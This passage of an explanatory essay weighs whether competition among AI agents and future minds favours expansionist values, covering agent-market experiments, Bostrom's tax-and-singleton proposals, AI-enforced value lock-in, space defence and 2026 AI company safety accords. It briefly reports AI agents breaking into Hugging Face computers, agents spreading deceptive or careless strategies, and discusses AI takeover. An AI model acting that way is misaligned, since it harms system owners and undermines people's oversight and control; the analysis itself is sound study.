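In most of these experiments, agents passed on a piece of text or a fixed strategy. The arithmetic agents all ran on the same unchanged model, and a new prompt could presumably have made any of them show its working again. "Silence is mandatory" is closer to an instruction than to something the agent ultimately wants. Training, which El and Zou used, comes closer to changing an agent's dispositions. But they tested the trained models only on the kinds of message they had trained them to write, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models became indifferent to truth in general.

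Chassang points out that outside the laboratory, agents in the Hugging Face attack passed on ideas through a shared message board without copying themselves. A later agent took over an earlier one's research, along with its mistaken belief about how the scoring worked. Goals could spread through messages in the same way, even if the underlying models never changed.

The populations were also very small. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder. Anything else in that founder's prompt, such as a polite tone, could have spread along with its brevity, as useless genes do at the edge of an expanding population. Ten runs are enough to show that accuracy fell, but a value that took over in one run might have done so by luck.

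The experimenters also decided which behaviour would be profitable. In the arithmetic market, the same starting population became more accurate or less accurate depending on whether agents were charged for mistakes or for tokens. The strong version of the claim about expansionist values requires an advantage that doesn't reverse from one environment to another, and a change in prices was enough to reverse the advantage of accuracy. These experiments don't show whether selection on expansionist values would reverse as easily in real markets.

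Deception and selfishness are also poor proxies for expansionist values. A swindler may want only a comfortable retirement, while an honest missionary may want to convert everyone. The farming game comes closest to testing whether competition favours expansionist values, because its agents choose how much to expand. But barrels given to humans can't be used for growth, so the game's rules guarantee that generous farms are at a disadvantage unless other farms enforce generosity.

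A better test would give lineages different ultimate aims, such as helping people, making art or simply multiplying, and let each decide when to invest and when to spend. If the strategy-stealing assumption is right, lineages that care about people or art would learn to invest first, and each aim would roughly keep its share of the population. Chassang's pragmatic enforcers follow a version of this policy because their principles require it, and they gave humans more than any other group did, although the share they gave kept falling.

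## Whether selection can be stopped or redirected

Norm enforcement slowed the decline of sharing on Chassang's farms but did not stop it. Selection on values requires Lewontin's three conditions, which are that agents differ in their values, pass them on, and spread more or less widely depending on them. It would stop completely if any one of these failed.

### Copying without errors

Digital storage can make accidental changes in values very rare. Suppose a mind's values are stored in a file of a billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on any day. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors a day. But a program could compare several copies daily and restore each bit to the majority version. An error would then survive only if the same bit flipped in most of the copies on the same day.

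| Copies compared | Average time between surviving errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 3 | 333 days |
| 5 | 270,000 years |
| 7 | 78 billion years |

Error-correcting codes give similar protection with less storage. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but a fire or a dishonest engineer could damage all seven at once. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman therefore propose spreading the copies over many places. They argue that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then disrupt an institution that preserved its values this way.

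Bostrom suggests encrypting the control systems of self-replicating machines, so that almost any random change would destroy a machine rather than give it new aims. Uploads could check that a copy was identical before running it, and parents could scan embryos for unwanted mutations.

Exact copying prevents new variation, but it makes heredity as strong as possible. If one program in a million already has multiplying as its only goal, all its copies will have that goal too. A society could instead remove heredity by requiring everyone to build new minds from a common template, whatever the builders valued. Expansionists could then create more minds than anyone else without creating more expansionists, as long as nobody evaded the rule.

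### New variants and existing expansionists

Even without copying errors, minds would change as they learned, enhanced themselves or exchanged parts. Preventing all such changes might require banning experiments and enhancement, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

He suggests "safety pacts" as a milder precaution. Before modifying itself, an upload could make a copy and let the copy reverse any changes it thought were for the worse. This would protect uploads from changes they would have rejected beforehand, but it would do little to restrain an upload that wanted to become more expansionist, because the copy would presumably want that too.

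Bostrom also assumes that some people alive today are already expansionists, who would make many copies of themselves if they could and would give up leisure to compete better. He sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical, so he thinks prevention can play only a supporting role, for example through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values.

### Changing what competition rewards

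Bostrom mainly proposes letting different types exist but changing which ones prosper. A society could ban the practices that give expansionists their advantage, but many of those practices are productive. He therefore prefers taxing these practices and subsidising eudaemonic agents.

Suppose expansionists' wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and eudaemonic agents' wealth by 4.5 per cent. The government takes 0.1 per cent of expansionists' wealth each year and divides it among eudaemonic agents in proportion to what they own, and they reinvest it. If the eudaemonic agents start with half of all wealth, the subsidy adds only 0.1 percentage points to their growth, so their share falls. Once it reaches 20 per cent, the subsidy adds 0.4 points. Both types then grow by 4.9 per cent, so their shares stop changing. A tax of 0.2 per cent would stabilise the eudaemonic share at 40 per cent.

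A small tax can therefore preserve a minority indefinitely, if officials can tell who belongs to it. Expansionists would have a reason to pose as eudaemonic agents, so the government would probably have to tax what people do rather than what they want. Bostrom would restrict only those expansionists who threaten to reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would make such a policy unnecessary by letting people who value eudaemonic lives pay for them. First, powerful expansionists might rob eudaemonic agents or get governments to pass unfair laws, and nobody yet has property rights in most of space. Second, eudaemonic agents or their descendants might change their values, which would shrink the group unless at least as many people converted the other way. Third, a million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist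 in the distant future, yet none might pay, because one person's contribution would make almost no difference.

Governments already handle the last of these problems by funding parks and museums from taxes. Theft by the most powerful agents is harder to prevent, because that requires a government stronger than they are.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in this way. A single country could tax its expansionists, but it would then grow more slowly than rivals that did not tax theirs, so selection would reappear among countries. In the example, the country grows by 4.9 per cent a year. If a rival grew by 5 per cent, the country's share of their combined wealth would fall from half to 1 per cent in about 4,600 years. If all the rates were a hundred times higher,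 as they might be among minds that copy themselves, this would take 46 years. Countries that expected to lose might also abandon their policies long before any rival overtook them.

A singleton would have no rivals, so it could accept the slower growth forever. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of leading powers. Bostrom also includes a shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. To govern distant colonies, the singleton could give every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on. It could delay widespread space settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

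The argument applies only to policies that reduce growth, as Bostrom recognises. A country that stopped its companies from wasting resources on races against one another might outgrow its neighbours. The argument also holds only if a country with a shrinking share is in danger, which may not be true if its borders are easy to defend. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers stable alliances and moral codes, so the claim that only a singleton would work rules out fewer options than it seems to.

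Bostrom describes how eudaemonic agents might survive even if there is no singleton at the outset. In a war over resources, he expects shifting alliances that include both efficient and eudaemonic agents. If technology let agents prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, rival coalitions would bargain for their support. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side could then be safe forever, because their allies could not betray them.

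Bostrom regards the victorious alliance as a kind of singleton, though a wasteful and risky way to reach one. Still, the example shows that less efficient agents don't have to outgrow everyone else if they are worth recruiting when the coalitions form. Those that join the losing side could lose everything.

### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Assadi distinguishes three conditions that could each prevent competition from producing a future almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If such a future is unavoidable without any of them, its probability is at least

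P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have failed. Assadi does not estimate these probabilities. If each were 50 per cent, the chance of an unchosen future would be at least 12.5 per cent, provided humanity did not become extinct first. Someone who puts the chance below 1 per cent must be very confident about at least one condition or fairly confident about all three. If each had a 20 per cent chance of failing, for example, the product would be 0.8 per cent. The formula gives only a minimum, because a world government could exist and still leave competition alone.

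Political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth can support life. Unequal growth might allow one country to conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to 15 per cent, and a similar acceleration today could greatly increase the share of a country that already has 15 per cent. But nuclear weapons can protect a much poorer state from conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, yet its weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

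Coordination can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered fishing spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along one spot each day, so nobody could secure the best spot by racing to it. They enforced these rules themselves.

Agreements between states are harder to sustain. Suppose two countries dispute some land and agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it. They could avoid fighting by giving the first country 60 per cent of the land. But the second may refuse, because the land would strengthen the first, which could then demand more. Governments could make promises not to do this more believable by depositing money they would forfeit if they broke the agreement. They could also build "treaty bots", machines that enforce the agreement automatically.

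Such machines would need software that both sides could trust. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote code for nuclear inspections that looked legitimate to expert reviewers but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AIs to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because large neural networks may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains.

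### Locking values in

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-In* to explain how a dominant power could use AI to lock in its values. The power would write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and give that AI control over the army and police. It would also store copies of the AI in many places. As the working AIs learned and changed, it could restart the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares restarting the original to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the American constitution means.

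The checking matters because a neural network doesn't usually store its goals separately from what it has learned. Restoring its original state could therefore erase that learning along with any change in its values. Using the original only as a judge avoids this loss, but it may have trouble judging situations that nobody had imagined when it was trained.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's military AIs. This would address the commitment problem Assadi describes and could hold selection back without a single world ruler.

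Values could also last because the people who hold them survive. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the government and army with copies of himself. People might also choose the preferences of their children or the AIs they build, or alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious beliefs.

Lock-in preserves whichever values prevail when it happens, so if expansionists have already taken over, it will protect them from everyone else. MacAskill's personal judgement is that events this century will settle about a third of the variation in how valuable the long-run future could be, which would leave most of it unsettled. He expects most of that third to come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover.

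### Territory that is easy to defend

If defenders had a large enough advantage, selection could stop even if nobody controlled everything. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems were very easy to defend, their first owners could hold them indefinitely. Owners might still trade systems or give them away, but a more efficient neighbour could not take one by force.

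A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence has the advantage in space. On that view, leaving locusts completely unrestrained would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident about this, which surprises him. If defence did not have the advantage, a peaceful civilisation would need an arsenal to match the locusts'.

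The 20 per cent figure also depends on who gets to the stars first, because strong defences protect locusts as well as their victims. Suppose locusts claim half the star systems during the initial race, and good agents lose everything if attackers have the advantage. If there is an 80 per cent chance that defenders have the advantage, good agents can expect to keep 40 per cent of all the star systems. The commenter lists a race to launch space probes as a separate problem that could disadvantage people who want more time to reflect.

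If territory in space is easy to defend, the original division would matter more than anything that came later. The powers might then need to agree only once, on how to divide space, instead of maintaining a world government forever. But they would have to agree before one of them was far enough ahead to ignore the others. A country that gained a billion times the energy of the sunlight reaching Earth could outgrow all others without fighting a war. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale space settlement and restricting attempts to seize resources beyond Earth.

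New technology can also end a defensive advantage. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farming peoples could not reach them by sea, but ships eventually removed that protection. Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe should isolate groups of galaxies more dependably.

### The costs of limiting competition

A power strong enough to prevent unwanted values from spreading would also be strong enough to oppress everyone. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that the rulers and subjects of a global totalitarian state would have no freer country in which to see another way to live. The state could stagnate without falling behind rivals, and stagnation might even make it more secure. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill adds that such a regime might not need to spy on its citizens if it had designed them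 to be loyal.

Carlsmith compares efforts to suppress future rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He also warns that people who call for more central control usually picture their favourite version of it, and may get a much worse one. He expects such control to have the same faults as guilds and monopolies, which protect their members by keeping better competitors out.

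Hanson fears that a world government would decay. Organisms, software, legal systems and companies all tend to get worse with age, and competitors normally replace them. A world government would have no competitor to replace it. For the same reason, Hanson worries about cultural drift when selection between cultures is weak. Decay could eventually break the government up, and selection would then resume among its successors.

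Mistakes might last as long as the system that protects them. For example, a constitution written by people who wrongly believed that some kinds of mind could not suffer might permit cruelty to those minds forever. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it could end once people can design their successors to agree with them.

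Restraint could also leave a civilisation weak against others. When an audience member asked about meeting power-seeking aliens, Carlsmith accepted that a civilisation that had limited its growth would lose or be drawn into a wasteful arms race. He guesses that no such aliens are within reach, because life is very rare and the universe is very large. If he is wrong, a singleton that controlled its own population would still have to compete with other civilisations.

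These drawbacks depend on how much a society tries to control. A ban on creating locusts would interfere with far fewer people than a general limit on reproduction or technology, but even a narrow ban would require finding out what people were building. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least from locust-like agents, despite the risks.

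### Common standards for AI companies

Present rules for AI companies are much more modest than anything Bostrom proposes. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, and says the White House was considering whether to make them legally binding.

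The Accord had no deadlines until the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are also due to announce by then how they will introduce controls that stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold board-level reviews by the same date. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

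Requiring all competitors to meet a minimum standard can reduce the reward for carelessness. Suppose one company spends 10 per cent of its revenue on safety and its rival spends 2 per cent. If both had to spend at least 6 per cent, the careful company's cost disadvantage would fall from 8 percentage points to 4. It would still be the only one paying for precautions above the minimum.

The minimum works only if a company expects to lose more by breaking it than it would save. If a breach saved $10 million and auditors caught half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million. The deposits Assadi describes could provide such a penalty. Under a voluntary accord, the main penalty is probably damage to the company's reputation.

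Competition with China makes stricter AI rules harder to adopt. In May 2026, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on government review of advanced AI models, saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead (Fortune, 2026). PPC Land reports that the order he later signed gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. These decisions resemble what Bostrom predicted, that powers will weaken policies that put them at a disadvantage before they are overtaken, though pressure from the industry also played a part. In the autumn, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026).

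American competition law may be another obstacle. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs cite a 12 September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation on slowing down, and the public support that leaders of the other three companies gave it that day. If the suit succeeds, companies may be reluctant to agree on restraint unless a government requires it. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #83* (2026) that a new campaign, Team Human, is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

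The Accord's standards concern how AI systems behave. A company that wants to grow as fast as possible can meet them all, so the standards are unlikely to change which owners' aims gain ground. They could have more effect on the AIs themselves. If auditors find agents that break into other computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, developers can stop using the models and training methods that produced them. That would help people keep control over which AI systems multiply.
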